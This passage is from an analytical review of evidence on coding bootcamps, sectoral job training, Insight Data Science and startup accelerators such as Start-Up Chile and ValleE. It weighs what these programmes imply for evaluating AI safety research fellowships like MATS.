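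Take-up was much better than in Medellín. *Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025), a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that 283 of the 402 women enrolled and 241 finished. Two to five months after the course, being offered a place had improved the women's coding skills and raised the share in jobs that involved coding by 6.7 percentage points, or 28%. *Leveraging Digital Tools for Women's Skills Development and Economic Empowerment* (2026), a review by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), gives a gain of 9.2 points for technology jobs and 12.7 points for either working or studying in technology. The definitions differ, but all three figures suggest that the course did help women move into the field.

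But overall employment fell by 7.2 points, and earnings did not change significantly. The course therefore changed the kind of work women did but did not help more of them find work. Most already had jobs and university education when they applied, so there was little room for employment to rise. Freund and colleagues suggest that participants in such programmes may hold out for technology jobs rather than accept other work. Some of the women may also have continued studying. Two to five months is too short to know whether waiting for a technology job helped them.

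Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), who ran the trial, interpret the results as an improvement in job quality. Technology jobs were more likely to offer flexible hours and work from home, and the women in them were more satisfied. Participants also coped better with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, perhaps because these jobs were easier to do remotely.

The trial probably understates the effect of attending a bootcamp compared with attending none, because about a third of the controls enrolled in another one. Around 70% of the women with an offer attended the course, so the offer raised bootcamp attendance by about 37 percentage points. If other bootcamps were equally good and women who declined their offers did not attend one, the effect of attending would be about 18 points (6.7 ÷ 0.37). Without adjusting for the controls who attended other bootcamps, it would be 9.6 points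 (6.7 ÷ 0.70).

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Freund and colleagues report that an online bootcamp in Peru, which admitted people by lottery, raised the share in entry-level technology jobs by only 1.2 percentage points and had no average effect on formal employment. Some of the courses helped and others seem to have done harm, probably because employers did not want the skills they taught. A Chilean study that used an admission cutoff found that formal employment rose by 8 points within six months of the programme's start. Outside the capital region, the gain had disappeared a year after the programme.

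Results were better when training led directly into a workplace. A Dutch programme, Make IT Work, combined six months of classes with a paid internship. In a randomised trial, its participants lost earnings during the training but afterwards earned about €500 more a month than the control group. In Haiti, graduates of a four-month data course all went on to internships, and about a year later they were 34 percentage points more likely to have a job than the comparison group. That study was small and did not assign places at random, so its estimate could easily be too high. But three-quarters of the employed graduates were still at the company where they had interned, so the internships probably helped.

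### Training tied to an industry

The strongest evidence that links with employers matter comes from American sectoral programmes, which train mostly low-income people for particular occupations in industries that are hiring, such as information technology and health care. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship. Per Scholas prepares adults for jobs in technical support and helps them earn certificates that employers recognise.

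Several of these programmes have held lotteries among qualified applicants. Jabbari and colleagues cite one trial of 1,014 people at three programmes and another of 2,564 people at four providers. Per Scholas took part in both, several years apart, and raised earnings each time. In a separate trial of Year Up with about 2,500 young people, those offered a place earned less than the control group during the training year. By the second half of the following year they earned about $1,900 more per quarter, and the gain lasted for years. Year Up costs roughly $28,000 per person, but employers who took interns paid more than half of that.

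*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviews these trials and finds that the programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34% after training. General job training in the United States has usually done much worse, with gains that were often small or short-lived. Earnings rose mostly because people moved into better-paid industries and occupations, and less because more people found work.

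The programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, and reject many of them. Screening can't explain the gains in these trials, because everyone in the lottery, including the control group, had already passed it. But the estimates apply to people who were ready for the training, and a programme that admitted everyone might achieve much less. Katz and colleagues see screening as useful because it picks out people who can complete the course and gives employers more reason to consider them.

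They put more weight on transferable skills that a certificate can verify. A firm has little reason to pay for training in such skills, because a competitor can hire the worker away afterwards. An outside organisation can therefore provide training that firms otherwise might not. Certificates also help people without degrees or contacts get past employers' usual filters, and providers who know the employers can recommend these candidates directly.

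It is harder to say how much each part of a programme contributes, because the trials randomised whole programmes. Winners received technical training, career advice, practical support and introductions to employers together. Comparing programmes that emphasise different parts gives only suggestive evidence, because their students, cities and industries also differ. An evaluator could learn more by giving everyone the course and choosing at random who also gets an internship. Jabbari and colleagues propose this for LaunchCode's apprenticeship.

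Like these programmes, a research fellowship screens applicants and introduces them to employers, but it differs in what it teaches. A certificate in technical support covers a known set of tasks, whereas employers judge a researcher mainly by publications and references. Applicants to safety fellowships also often have strong degrees and other good options, so they are likely to gain less than a Per Scholas student from access to jobs that would otherwise be out of reach.

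### Who misses out on the job

None of these trials shows whether participants took jobs from other people. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) measures this displacement in a French programme in which private agencies gave young, educated job seekers intensive help with finding work.

The researchers randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to groups in which none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible job seekers would be offered help. Within each area, they then chose at random who received the offers. This let them compare unassisted job seekers who had to compete with assisted ones to job seekers in areas where nobody was assisted. If assisted job seekers took jobs that others would have got, the first group would do worse than the second.

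Suppose 20% of job seekers find a stable job in areas without the programme. In areas where half of them get help, 21% of those with help and 18% of those without it find one. The help has raised participants' chances by one point and lowered everyone else's by two, so the overall rate has fallen to 19.5%. An ordinary trial in these areas would still report a gain of three points.

The real results were worryingly close to this pattern. After eight months, job seekers who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same area who had not. Part of that gain came at the expense of the people without help, who did worse than similar people in areas the programme had not reached. These losses were larger where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The participants' advantage also faded. Crépon and colleagues concluded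 that the programme had very little net benefit.

Training programmes may not all have this problem. The French agencies mostly helped people to search and apply, which can help one applicant get a job ahead of another without creating a new one. Training can allow an employer to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. When a Per Scholas graduate leaves a shop job for technical support, someone else can take the shop job. The sectoral trials did not vary the share of people trained in each area, so they can't show how often either happened.

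A small research field is likely to resemble the French case if budgets fix the number of jobs and fellowship alumni compete for them mainly with each other. The effect would grow as fellowships reached a larger share of the applicants. This may already be the situation for junior research jobs in AI safety.

The outcome would be different if organisations were leaving posts empty for lack of good enough candidates, or if funders paid for more posts when strong candidates appeared. Repeating the French experiment to find out whether either is true of AI safety would be difficult. France has hundreds of local labour markets, but safety organisations recruit internationally from much the same pool, so there are few separate places in which to vary the number of fellows.

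## Insight Data Science and fellowships paid for by employers

Employers hired Insight Data Science's graduates and, for most of the programme's known history, also paid for it. Jake Klamka, a physicist by training, ran the first session in 2012 for eight people, all of whom found jobs, at companies including Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter. The original programme helped people with doctorates become data scientists, who use statistics and programming to answer a company's questions or build features such as film recommendations. Insight later opened programmes for engineers. The original programme's strong applicants, small groups and independent projects make it more like a safety fellowship than a bootcamp.

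Klamka got the idea from hiring managers. In Y Combinator's interview *Transitioning from Academia to Data Science* (2019), he recalls asking them why they weren't hiring the talented scientists he knew. They said these scientists were probably "one to two months away" from being ready, but nobody on their teams had time to mentor them for that long.

The fellowship was full-time for seven weeks, and Insight's *Data Science Fellows Program* promised "No classes, no textbooks". Fellows spent the first week choosing a problem, either their own or a startup's, and the next two or three weeks building something to solve it. One fellow made a tool that took a homeowner's address and worked out whether solar panels would be worth buying. Data scientists and former fellows gave advice, and hiring companies came to describe their work. In *5 Pros and 5 Cons of Insight Data Science Fellowship* (2019),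 a former fellow reports going to about 40 of these one-hour talks. In the last three weeks, each fellow gave a short demonstration to six to eight of the 30 to 40 companies taking part, then began interviewing with those that were interested.

The project mainly helped people get an interview. Silburt (2018), an astrophysicist who joined Bloomberg through Insight, found that no interviewer asked about the project after the first presentation.

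### What the companies paid for

Fellows paid no tuition. Companies paid Insight when they hired a fellow (Hausmann, 2018, *How to Attract Top Data Science Talent*), and Silburt understood that Insight earned a commission only on a fellow's first job. The size of the fee doesn't seem to be public. Fellows covered their own living costs, and Silburt spent about $12,000 between leaving a university post and starting at Bloomberg.

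Under these terms, Insight earned money when a fellow found a job, even if the fellow would have found one without the programme. Suppose the fee is $20,000, and the fellowship would raise one applicant's chance of finding a data science job from 80% to 95% and another's from 20% to 60%. Insight can expect to earn $19,000 from the first and $12,000 from the second, although it would help the second more. A programme funded by hiring fees therefore has good reason to admit people who are already nearly employable.

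Klamka says that when he chose the early fellows, he asked the heads of data teams what persuaded them to hire someone. They mentioned curiosity and side projects, so he looked for both, and he turned away scientists who saw data science only as a fallback. One early fellow, a mathematician at Berkeley, had learned Python and was analysing data in her spare time before she applied. She later joined Facebook. Insight may well have helped her, but she was already close to what the companies wanted.

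A commission could also tempt a programme to push fellows into the first job on offer, though this didn't happen to Silburt. Silburt had an offer from another company that was about to expire, and Insight's commission was already safe, but a programme director pressed Bloomberg to move faster because Silburt preferred to work there.

### Who got in

Insight told employers that it received more than 15,000 applications a year and that the top 8% joined, which would be about 1,200 fellows. Klamka's figure of just over 300 fellows per session, with three sessions a year, gives about 900, or 6% of applicants. A fellow quoted in University of Rochester Medical Center's *A Summer Adventure in San Francisco as an Insight* had heard 3%. The rate probably varied between programmes and years, but Insight was very selective by any of these figures.

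Insight put its running totals in recruitment notices, which universities passed on to their students. The figures below come from Purdue Engineering's *Insight Data Fellows Programs*, USC Viterbi's *Insight's Fall Fellowships* (2018), Illinois Physics' *Upcoming Deadlines for Insight Data Science Programs* (2019), a notice from Vanderbilt School of Medicine, and *Request to Share* (Childress, 2020), an email from an Insight admissions coordinator to an MIT staff member.

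| Date of notice | Alumni claimed | Companies where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the January 2018 session | 900+ | 250+ |
| July 2018 | 1,400+ | 250+ |
| April 2019 | 2,000+ | 700+ |
| Early 2020 | 3,000+ | 700+ |
| October 2020 | 3,500+ | 700+ |

The number of companies nearly tripled in nine months while the number of alumni rose by less than half. The most likely explanation is that the figure of 250 was out of date. Two people separately copied the list of data science fellows from Insight's website, and it already included 383 companies.

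Both copies of the list contain 794 fellows. The earlier one, *Analysis of Insight Data Science Fellows* (2018), notes that this was far fewer than the 1,400 alumni Insight advertised. Some of the missing people had probably attended the other programmes, and the later copy, *Insight Data Science Fellows*, reports that an interviewer said Insight had stopped updating the list. If the list left out fellows who had not found jobs, it would also overstate the programme's success.

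The list still shows whom Insight admitted. About 65% of the fellows had recently finished a doctorate and another 29% had been postdocs. Almost a third came from physics or astrophysics and a tenth from neuroscience. They had attended 198 universities, but nearly half came from just 20, led by Stanford with 79 fellows and Berkeley with 53. Only three had started as interns or in junior roles, while 15% to 18% held senior positions, depending on how the two authors counted. As with Codesmith's senior engineers, much of that success must come from what the fellows brought with them.

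The later copy came from a rejected applicant with a doctorate in political science from a university outside the United States. In *My Experience with Insight Fellowship*, the applicant describes starting to code in Python only in February 2019, applying three times that year and failing after five interviews. The applicant came away with the impression that Insight expected people to have data science experience already, then spent about four weeks on a home-made version of the Insight project, collecting financial data and modelling how newly listed companies performed on their first day of trading.

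If many rejected applicants trained themselves this way, comparing them with fellows would understate the value of the training. These applicants would still lack Insight's introductions to employers, which the writer thought valuable.

### The switch to charging fellows

By the summer of 2020, Insight was charging fellows. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, they could pay $24,000, upfront or through a loan, or sign an income-share agreement (the arrangement Lambda School used) that took 12% of their gross income for two years. Insight waived or refunded the charge unless the fellow accepted a relevant job paying at least $90,000 within six months. At the average salary and bonus Insight reported, the income share would cost a fellow about $33,000.

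A university notice from October 2020, UCSB GradPost (2020), still called the fellowship tuition-free. But it also listed two programmes, in security and product management, that Insight had already suspended because of the pandemic, so it was probably repeating old text. It is unclear whether companies also kept paying Insight. The waiver largely preserved the old incentive, because Insight still earned nothing from a fellow who failed to find a well-paid job.

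I found few sources on Insight after 2020. Insight had moved all its programmes online, and Childress's email invited applications for a session starting in January 2021. An anonymous fellow's review, Glassdoor's *Best-of-breed DS boot camp* (2022), complains about the "current pricing structure", which suggests that the programme may have lasted until then. Course Report's *Insight Data Science* lists it as closed, and Altss' *Insight Data Science*, an entry in a database for investors, lists the company as inactive, but neither gives a date or a reason.

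The pandemic is an obvious possible cause, but the gap Insight filled may also have been closing. The rejected applicant thought specialised degrees had made the field much more competitive, and had spoken to a recent fellow who could not find a job. Silburt noticed that original projects were becoming harder to find as data science matured.

A similar scheme in London gives employers more time to assess each candidate. Faculty, an AI company, advertises a nine-week fellowship that starts with two weeks of lectures and workshops, then a six-week project at a host company. Applicants take a coding test and an interview. Faculty describes the programme as fully funded but doesn't state what hosts pay. It reports more than 450 alumni and says that hosts hire over 95% of fellows. The most recent round it advertises is for spring 2025, and it is unclear whether the scheme is still running.

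The 95% hiring rate is higher than Insight's placement rate, but a company that agrees to host a fellow for six weeks may already have a vacancy in mind. The host also sees how the fellow works before deciding whether to hire them, much as employers did with LaunchCode's apprentices. A high hiring rate could reflect good training, careful selection or a well-run trial period.

### Teaching, certifying and introducing

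Insight reported impressive results. Of those who finished, 88% accepted a job in their chosen field within six months, and the median wait was eight weeks. The two fellows' rougher impressions are broadly consistent with this. According to Insight's *Fellow Outcomes*, people who attended between 2017 and 2019 started on an average of $127,363, 24% above market rates on the jobs site Glassdoor.

Glassdoor's averages don't provide a comparison group, because they cover anyone who reports a salary for a similar job, while most data science fellows had doctorates and had passed a hard selection. There seems to be no available study comparing Insight's fellows with similar people who didn't attend. Individual accounts are mixed. One member of Silburt's cohort had searched for six months without success and was then among the first to be hired. But a colleague from Silburt's old department got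 a job at one of Insight's partner companies by applying directly, without giving up a salary in the meantime.

A fellowship like this can teach skills, certify that a person is good, and reduce the time that employers and candidates spend looking for each other. Insight probably did some of each. Fellows learned the database language SQL and how to think about a product's users. Having Insight on a CV showed that someone had passed a difficult selection. Insight also introduced fellows to companies that were hiring, including smaller ones they might never have considered. Silburt claimed to have been qualified for the Bloomberg job beforehand and credited Insight with putting the application "at the top of the pile".

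Certification can be worth money to an employer even if no fellow's career changes. Suppose each interview costs a company $1,000 in staff time, and one ordinary applicant in ten is good enough to hire. The company spends $10,000 on interviews for each hire. If one Insight fellow in two is good enough, it spends only $2,000, so it saves money if Insight's fee is below $8,000. This holds even if the fellow learned nothing and would have found an equally good job elsewhere. Companies that interview for themselves are hard to fool, so their willingness to pay is decent evidence that Insight was useful to them, but much weaker evidence of a treatment effect on fellows. Some of the saving may also come at the expense of other employers, who then choose from a weaker pool.

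Only an experiment that varies the parts of a programme could properly separate these benefits. An evaluator could randomly divide applicants who passed selection into four groups. In a hypothetical result, 50% of those who get nothing find a data science job within six months, compared with 56% of those who may only tell employers they were selected, 68% of those who also get introductions, and 72% of those who get the training as well. Certification then adds 6 percentage points, introductions 12 and training 4. Reliably detecting a 6-point gain would take about 1,100 people in each group. Insight might have recruited that many over several years, but MATS, with about 600 finalists in its summer 2026 round, could not do so alone.

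Later earnings are easier to get and provide some evidence of whether a program builds skill or only certifies it. Once an employer has watched someone work, the certificate matters less, so an advantage based on certification alone should shrink over a few years, while one based on skill should last. But a good first job also teaches people a lot, so even an advantage that began with certification could last.

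Asking alumni is even easier. The website that reports the 2025 MATS alumni survey has no named author or publisher, but it uses the programme's application records, so it probably comes from MATS or someone working for it. Skill was the most common single answer, but according to the website's written summary, alumni named connections and a stronger CV more often. That is true only in the sense that a stronger CV, connections and mentors' references together received more than twice as many mentions as skill, and one person may have made several of those mentions.

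Alumni may also misjudge what helped them. They can remember an introduction that led to an interview, but they rarely find out what persuaded the employer. A mentor's reference is especially hard to classify, because it can be evidence of both the ability a fellow already had and what the fellow learned during the programme.

A fellowship place is a useful signal to employers only to the extent that the programme selects well. MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, all the application measures together explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in those ratings. These results cover only admitted applicants, most of whom had strong applications, so they probably understate how well the process separates good applicants from weak ones. An employer can reasonably treat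 admission to MATS as a good sign, but the application scores would be much less help in choosing between two fellows.

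## Start-Up Chile and the evidence on startup accelerators

Insight earned its fee when a company hired a fellow, whereas a startup accelerator usually takes a small share of each company it admits. It puts a group of young companies through mentoring, talks and deadlines together over a fixed period, typically three months. The program ends with a "demo day", when the founders give short presentations to investors. Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019), in *Do Accelerators Work?*, trace the idea to Y Combinator, which Paul Graham and three others founded in 2005. Y Combinator's founders borrowed much of the idea from universities. The first group met over the summer break, and each team got about as much money as a graduate student's summer stipend.

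By the early 2010s, a leading accelerator received 1,000 to 2,000 applications for each cohort and typically paid $15,000 to $20,000 for 6% to 8% of a company. A third of the American startups that raised a first major round of venture capital in 2015 had been through an accelerator. Like a placement rate, that figure doesn't show how many would have raised the money anyway. Accelerators have the same incentive as Insight to pick likely winners, because a share in a company that would have succeeded without help is worth just as much as a share in one that needed it.

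### Two selections in Santiago

The Chilean government launched Start-Up Chile in August 2010 to attract founders from around the world, and the program takes no share of their companies. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee studied its first seven cohorts in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2017). Each startup received six months of shared office space and about $40,000, paid in two instalments. Founders had to move to Chile. They also had to collect points through activities such as speaking at schools or mentoring local entrepreneurs, according to *Business Accelerators* (2014), an early draft of the study.

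Three to five judges scored each application, and a Californian company averaged the scores and ranked the startups. The government decided beforehand how many to admit, normally 100. Applicants didn't know who their judges were, and each judge saw only about ten applications, so nobody could easily get a particular startup above the cutoff. This makes the ranking well suited to a regression discontinuity design.

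However, officials selected only about 75% of the top 100 and filled the other places from startups ranked between 101 and 300. Some founders also turned down their offers. As a result, ranking just above the cutoff raised a startup's chance of taking part by only 16 to 32 percentage points, depending on how the researchers fitted the lines.

To estimate the effect of taking part, the researchers had to divide any difference in results at the cutoff by this increase. If the increase is 20 percentage points, dividing by 0.20 also multiplies any chance difference between the two groups by five, which makes the estimate much less precise.

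Two months into the programme, participants could compete for a place in its entrepreneurship school. They gave a five-minute pitch, which judges scored out of five, and about one in five got in. Those who did had monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set targets and reported on their progress. They also represented Start-Up Chile at public events, met well-known visitors and appeared on its website. The school had no official pass mark, but staff told the researchers that they generally rejected anyone who scored below 3.6. This fits the records, which show that 8% of startups with scores from 3.1 to 3.5 got in, compared with 54% of those from 3.6 to 4.0.

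The first comparison covers 3,258 applicants, 616 of whom took part. The second covers 276 startups that pitched, 59 of which entered the school. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee looked for later results on Facebook, LinkedIn and a database of startup funding. They also used a survey of all applicants, which had a 9% response rate, and a survey of participants, which had a 72% response rate. The table gives some of their estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

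| Outcome | Effect of money and office space | Effect of adding the school |
|---|---|---|
| Raised money (web records) | −0.5 (± 17) | +21 (± 23) |
| Raised money (surveys) | −35 (± 67) | +46 (± 39) |
| Still operating (web records) | −4 (± 46) | +9 (± 36) |
| Still operating (surveys) | −40 (± 68) | −4 (± 43) |

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee conclude that schooling combined with money and space helped startups raise funds and grow, but they find no evidence that money and space helped on their own. They report that the school roughly doubled the number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8, and tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000.

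The tripling is doubtful. It comes from an estimate of 3.03 in natural logarithms, which taken literally would mean a 21-fold increase. Neither reading makes much sense when most startups raised nothing and count as zero. The natural logarithm of $1 million is 13.8, so if an extra 21% of startups raised $1 million each, that alone would produce an estimate of 2.9. The estimate therefore seems to be mostly another measure of how many more startups raised anything.

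### How far to trust the Chilean result

The finding about money and office space is weaker than it sounds. In a simple comparison, participants were about 6 points more likely than other applicants to raise money. That gap disappears at the cutoff, possibly because it came entirely from selection. But the estimate at the cutoff has a margin of error of 17 points either way, so it can't rule out a 6-point effect, or one twice as large. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee reply that their estimates change sign across versions of the analysis, and that their calculations suggest the sample was usually large enough. But very noisy estimates also change sign. The 2014 draft stated more carefully that the results did not allow the researchers to rule out that the programme had no impact.

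The evidence for the school is better but still thin. Only 77 startups scored from 3.1 to 3.5 and 54 from 3.6 to 4.0. The estimate from web records is significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level, and removing a single startup can make it insignificant even at the 10% level. Using only startups within one point of the cutoff score raised the web estimate to 31 points and lowered the survey estimate to 22, both with even wider margins of error.

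The outcome measures are also poor. Web records show that 2.6% of all applicants raised money from specialised investors, while 58% of the participants who answered the survey said they had raised money, which could include money from their families. Among those participants' startups, survival according to the web was not correlated with survival according to the survey. Part of the reason is that the survey came up to two years later, but two good measures of survival should still be correlated. The school could also have made startups easier to find online without making them more successful. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee checked for this and found that startups in the school were no more likely to have a profile on AngelList, a site for investors, or to answer the survey.

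Their estimates apply only to startups near each cutoff. The school seems to have helped those startups by 21 points, whereas the simple gap between everyone in the school and everyone who missed out was 9 points. Selection usually makes such gaps larger than the true effect. The researchers suggest that borderline startups had the most to learn, while the best ones would have done well anyway. That is plausible, but with a margin of error of 23 points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

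Even if the school worked, it is unclear why. It combined advice, deadlines, introductions and publicity, so some of the gain may come from certification. Everyone who pitched had also received the grant, so we can't tell from the study whether the school would have worked without it. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research, although the main finding about the basic programme is not favourable.

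The Chilean setting has the advantage that only 2% of rejected applicants found funding from another accelerator, so most of the control group received no accelerator funding. Rejected applicants to a safety fellowship can more easily join a similar one.

### Leading American accelerators

Many accelerators choose companies by discussion rather than from a ranked list, so researchers can't compare companies just above and below a cutoff. Hallen and colleagues persuaded three leading American accelerators to share records from four cohorts in 2011 and 2012, which drew more than 3,100 applicants. They compared 45 startups that got in with 217 that reached the second-to-last round but did not get in. The choice between them was often close, and one director described a meeting that lasted seven and a half hours.

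The researchers then weighted the startups to make the two groups more alike. They predicted each startup's chance of admission from factors including the founders' education, work experience and earlier fundraising. In the usual version of this method, a rejected startup counts for more if it resembles the accepted ones. One with an 80% chance of admission counts as five (1 ÷ 0.2), while one with a 20% chance counts as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

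In three of the four cohorts, accepted startups raised 47% to 171% more money over the next two to three years than startups that narrowly missed out. Some accelerators had no effect or a negative effect on other outcomes. Experienced founders often benefited as well as inexperienced ones, which is some evidence that strong applicants can gain from accelerators. Participants were also more likely to leave their other jobs, so part of the effect may come from working on the company full-time.

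Like any form of matching, this misses whatever the directors noticed in interviews that isn't in the records. They argued for seven hours, so they presumably considered more than degrees and job titles. Missing data could bias the comparison in the other direction. The researchers could not find enough information on 27 of the rejected startups, and 11 of those had left almost no trace. If they had failed, leaving them out would make the rejected group look too successful and the accelerators less useful than they are.

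These were also leading programmes. In a much larger study, Youn Baek and Deepak Hegde used data on 750,000 American startups and 329 accelerators to try to separate what each accelerator adds from the quality of the companies it admits. According to Techstars' *Why 60% to 80% of Accelerators Fail Founders* (2026), the study found that 60% to 80% of accelerators left startups worse off than if they hadn't joined, while a small group produced large and lasting gains. Techstars is itself an accelerator and uses the study to advertise its programmes, but it doesn't give the study's estimate for Techstars. As evidence of its own quality, it cites a magazine ranking and the total raised by its alumni, which doesn't separate the programme's effect from the quality of the companies it admitted.

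### When closing sooner is a benefit

Accelerators may help some founders by persuading them to close their companies, so survival may be a poor measure of success. Yu (2020), in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that had not attended one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money before closing. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported these findings.

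Yu's explanation is that founders learn sooner from an accelerator's feedback whether their company is any good. Suppose ten people start companies and only two of the ideas can work. Without an accelerator, the other eight founders each spend three years and $300,000 before giving up. If an accelerator leads them to stop after one year and $100,000, they save a total of 16 years of work and $1.6 million. But after two years, only 20% of the accelerator's companies would have survived, compared with 100% of the same companies without an accelerator.

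Closures could also be a bad sign, since an accelerator might give poor advice or talk a founder out of an idea that needed more time. Matching makes this harder to judge, because accelerators may attract riskier companies that would have closed quickly anyway.

A randomised experiment deals with that problem. *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2026) tested short, intensive training for founders, similar to what accelerators offer, with 553 science and technology startups in 12 shared workspaces across the United States. Startups that received the training were more likely to close, and closed sooner. The trained startups that survived were more likely to raise money than surviving startups in the control group, raised more of it and did so faster. They also had more employees and higher revenue.

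The effect on closures is causal, but the comparison between survivors is harder to interpret because the training changed who survived. Suppose that each group has 100 startups, of which 20 raise money, and that 60 trained startups and 40 controls close without raising any. Half of the trained survivors have then raised money (20 of 40), compared with a third of the surviving controls (20 of 60), even though the training only led more of the unfunded startups to close and didn't help any startup raise money. That would still fit Bailey and colleagues' interpretation that founders with weaker ideas sensibly decided to quit, but it would not mean that the training had improved the stronger companies.

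Founders who closed a company after the training were also less likely to start another. They may have learned that they were not suited to founding companies, or they may just have been discouraged. A safety fellow who discovers in three months that research does not suit them may likewise have benefited, although they would count as a failure in a placement rate.

### Which designs go with better results

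*Poised for growth* (Assenova and Amit, 2024) uses data from 408 accelerators on 8,580 startups that had passed a first screening, 4,020 of which took part. It weights the startups in the same way as Hallen and colleagues. A year later, participants were more likely to have raised venture capital than the startups that did not take part. They also had more revenue and full-time employees, and paid higher wages.

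In this sample, 40% of accelerators provided no initial funding, 41% had no structured curriculum and 30% held no formal pitching events. On average, startups gained more from programmes with a curriculum, pitching events and advice specific to their industry. The curriculum seemed to help most when founders were first-time entrepreneurs or had less formal education, which fits the idea that it teaches things other founders already know.

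Startups in single-industry cohorts tended to gain more revenue, while those in mixed cohorts tended to raise more money from investors. Assenova and Amit argue that people in the same industry know its customers and rules, whereas a mixed group produces more unusual ideas, which appeal to investors. The best design for a programme may therefore depend on what it wants participants to achieve.

These accelerators did not choose their designs at random, so a programme with a good curriculum may also have better staff, more money or stronger applicants, which others would not gain by copying the curriculum. The findings are more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding how to run a programme.

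### Generous and strict judges in Cali

A study of admissions to ValleE, an accelerator run by the chamber of commerce in Cali, Colombia, doesn't rely on applicants close to a cutoff. The three-month programme offers about 100 hours of classes, regular advice and publicity, but no money. For the first cohort, in 2015, staff chose 135 applicants they thought had high potential. They randomly assigned each applicant three judges from a pool of 50, and admitted the 35 applicants with the highest average scores.

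*Identifying and boosting "gazelles"* (González-Uribe and Reyes, 2021) estimates the effect of the accelerator on companies by using the fact that some judges gave higher scores than others for the same work. Gazelles are young companies that grow very fast. Each judge scored about eight applicants alongside different colleagues, so the researchers could work out which judges were consistently generous and estimate the score each startup would have received from average judges.

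Suppose two startups both deserve a score of 0.72, and the cutoff is 0.74. If one has generous judges who add 0.05 and the other has strict judges who take off 0.05, the first gets in with 0.77 and the second misses out with 0.67, purely by luck. Differences of this size were common in Cali, where the most generous quarter of panels added between 0.05 and 0.21. The method works if the judges' generosity affects a startup only by changing whether it gets in. That is a reasonable assumption here because applicants never saw their scores and almost none of the judges worked with participants.

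In *Managerial Springboards*, González-Uribe, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) say the earlier study found a positive average effect on companies. The effect came mainly from strong startups, which did better if admitted than equally strong startups rejected by strict judges. In Chile, by contrast, the researchers thought that borderline startups had gained more than the best ones. Both studies are small, so it is hard to say whether the programmes really differed in this way.

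### What employees took with them

*Managerial Springboards* follows the people who worked at these startups, including their founders. One part of the study uses LinkedIn profiles to compare 6,401 employees of accelerated startups across the Americas with similar employees of startups that had not been through an accelerator. The other uses Colombian social security records up to 2022 to follow people from the companies that had applied to ValleE.

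Employees did better after their startup went through an accelerator. In Colombia, their monthly wages rose about 14% more than those of employees at rejected startups, or roughly $500 to $600 a year, and they were no more likely to leave formal employment. In the LinkedIn data, they were more likely to move into management, and their expected pay rose 3.5% more. Most of the gains came after people moved to another company, and employees of startups that later closed gained too. An accelerator whose companies mostly fail may therefore do more good than their survival rate suggests.

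The two parts of the study have different weaknesses. LinkedIn doesn't show pay, so the researchers estimated it from average American wages for each occupation. The Colombian records show actual wages but not occupations, so the researchers counted people as managers if they earned more than about two and a half times the minimum wage. The finding that more people became managers therefore partly repeats the wage finding. The records also cover only 16 of ValleE's 35 participants. The outcomes of the 127 people who worked at those 16 companies at some point depended partly on how the companies fared, which the main margins of error do not seem to take into account.

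González-Uribe and colleagues then ask whether employees gained because they learned something, because the accelerator's name impressed employers, or because it gave them useful contacts. If contacts were the main reason, employees should often have moved to other companies linked to the accelerator. But the LinkedIn results hardly changed when the researchers excluded jobs at accelerator-backed companies. No one from the first ValleE cohort moved to another startup in that cohort, and employees of participating startups spent more of their later careers outside Cali.

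To test whether the gains came from the accelerator's reputation, an effect known as certification, the researchers looked at startups that had closed. They argue that a failed company should no longer impress employers, so gains from reputation should disappear, but the gains persisted. The researchers also found that people moved into jobs that involved more complex thinking and fewer routine tasks, which fits the idea that they had learned something. Those without a business education gained the most.

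The researchers go too far in saying that these results rule out certification as the main explanation. Employers know that most startups fail, so someone whose failed startup had been chosen by a respected accelerator may still look better to them than someone whose failed startup had not. The test for contacts is also narrow, because a mentor can recommend someone to a company that has never been involved with an accelerator.

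The timing of the wage gain is better evidence for learning. In the LinkedIn data, the gain became clear only in the third year after the accelerator, whereas a gain from certification alone should be largest at first and then fade.

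## Backing people before they have a project

Accelerators choose existing companies, but a few programmes choose people, sometimes before they have a co-founder or an idea. Entrepreneur First, an investment company that began in 2011, has built its whole business on this. Under its current London terms, it gives each person it admits £6,000 and brings the group together for 12 weeks to try out co-founders and ideas. Teams then pitch to an investment committee, and those that succeed get $125,000 for 8% of their company. They can take another $125,000 if they register the company in Delaware and move to San Francisco for a further 12 weeks. Anyone who doesn't form a company, or whose team the committee turns down, keeps the £6,000 and owes nothing.

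Entrepreneur First says 80% of participants find a co-founder within eight weeks, but the share who then receive investment doesn't seem to be public. According to an older description in IncubatorList's *Entrepreneur First*, the programme admitted up to 100 people twice a year from thousands of applicants, and had helped more than 1,000 people create over 200 companies worth a combined $1.5 billion. If each company had two founders, about 40% of participants ended up with a company. The best known companies include Magic Pony Technology, which Twitter bought in 2016, and Tractable, which uses AI to assess damage to cars.

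The Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel's foundation has run since 2011, pays young people to leave university or never start. The foundation doubled the grant from $100,000 to $200,000 for the 2025 class, and the 2026 fellows will each get $250,000 over two years. Fellows must work on their projects full-time, and most probably have an idea when they apply, so the fellowship is a less pure example than Entrepreneur First of backing people before they have a project. The latest class has 12 people, who join more than 300 earlier fellows (Specter, *Thiel Fellows 2026*, 2026).

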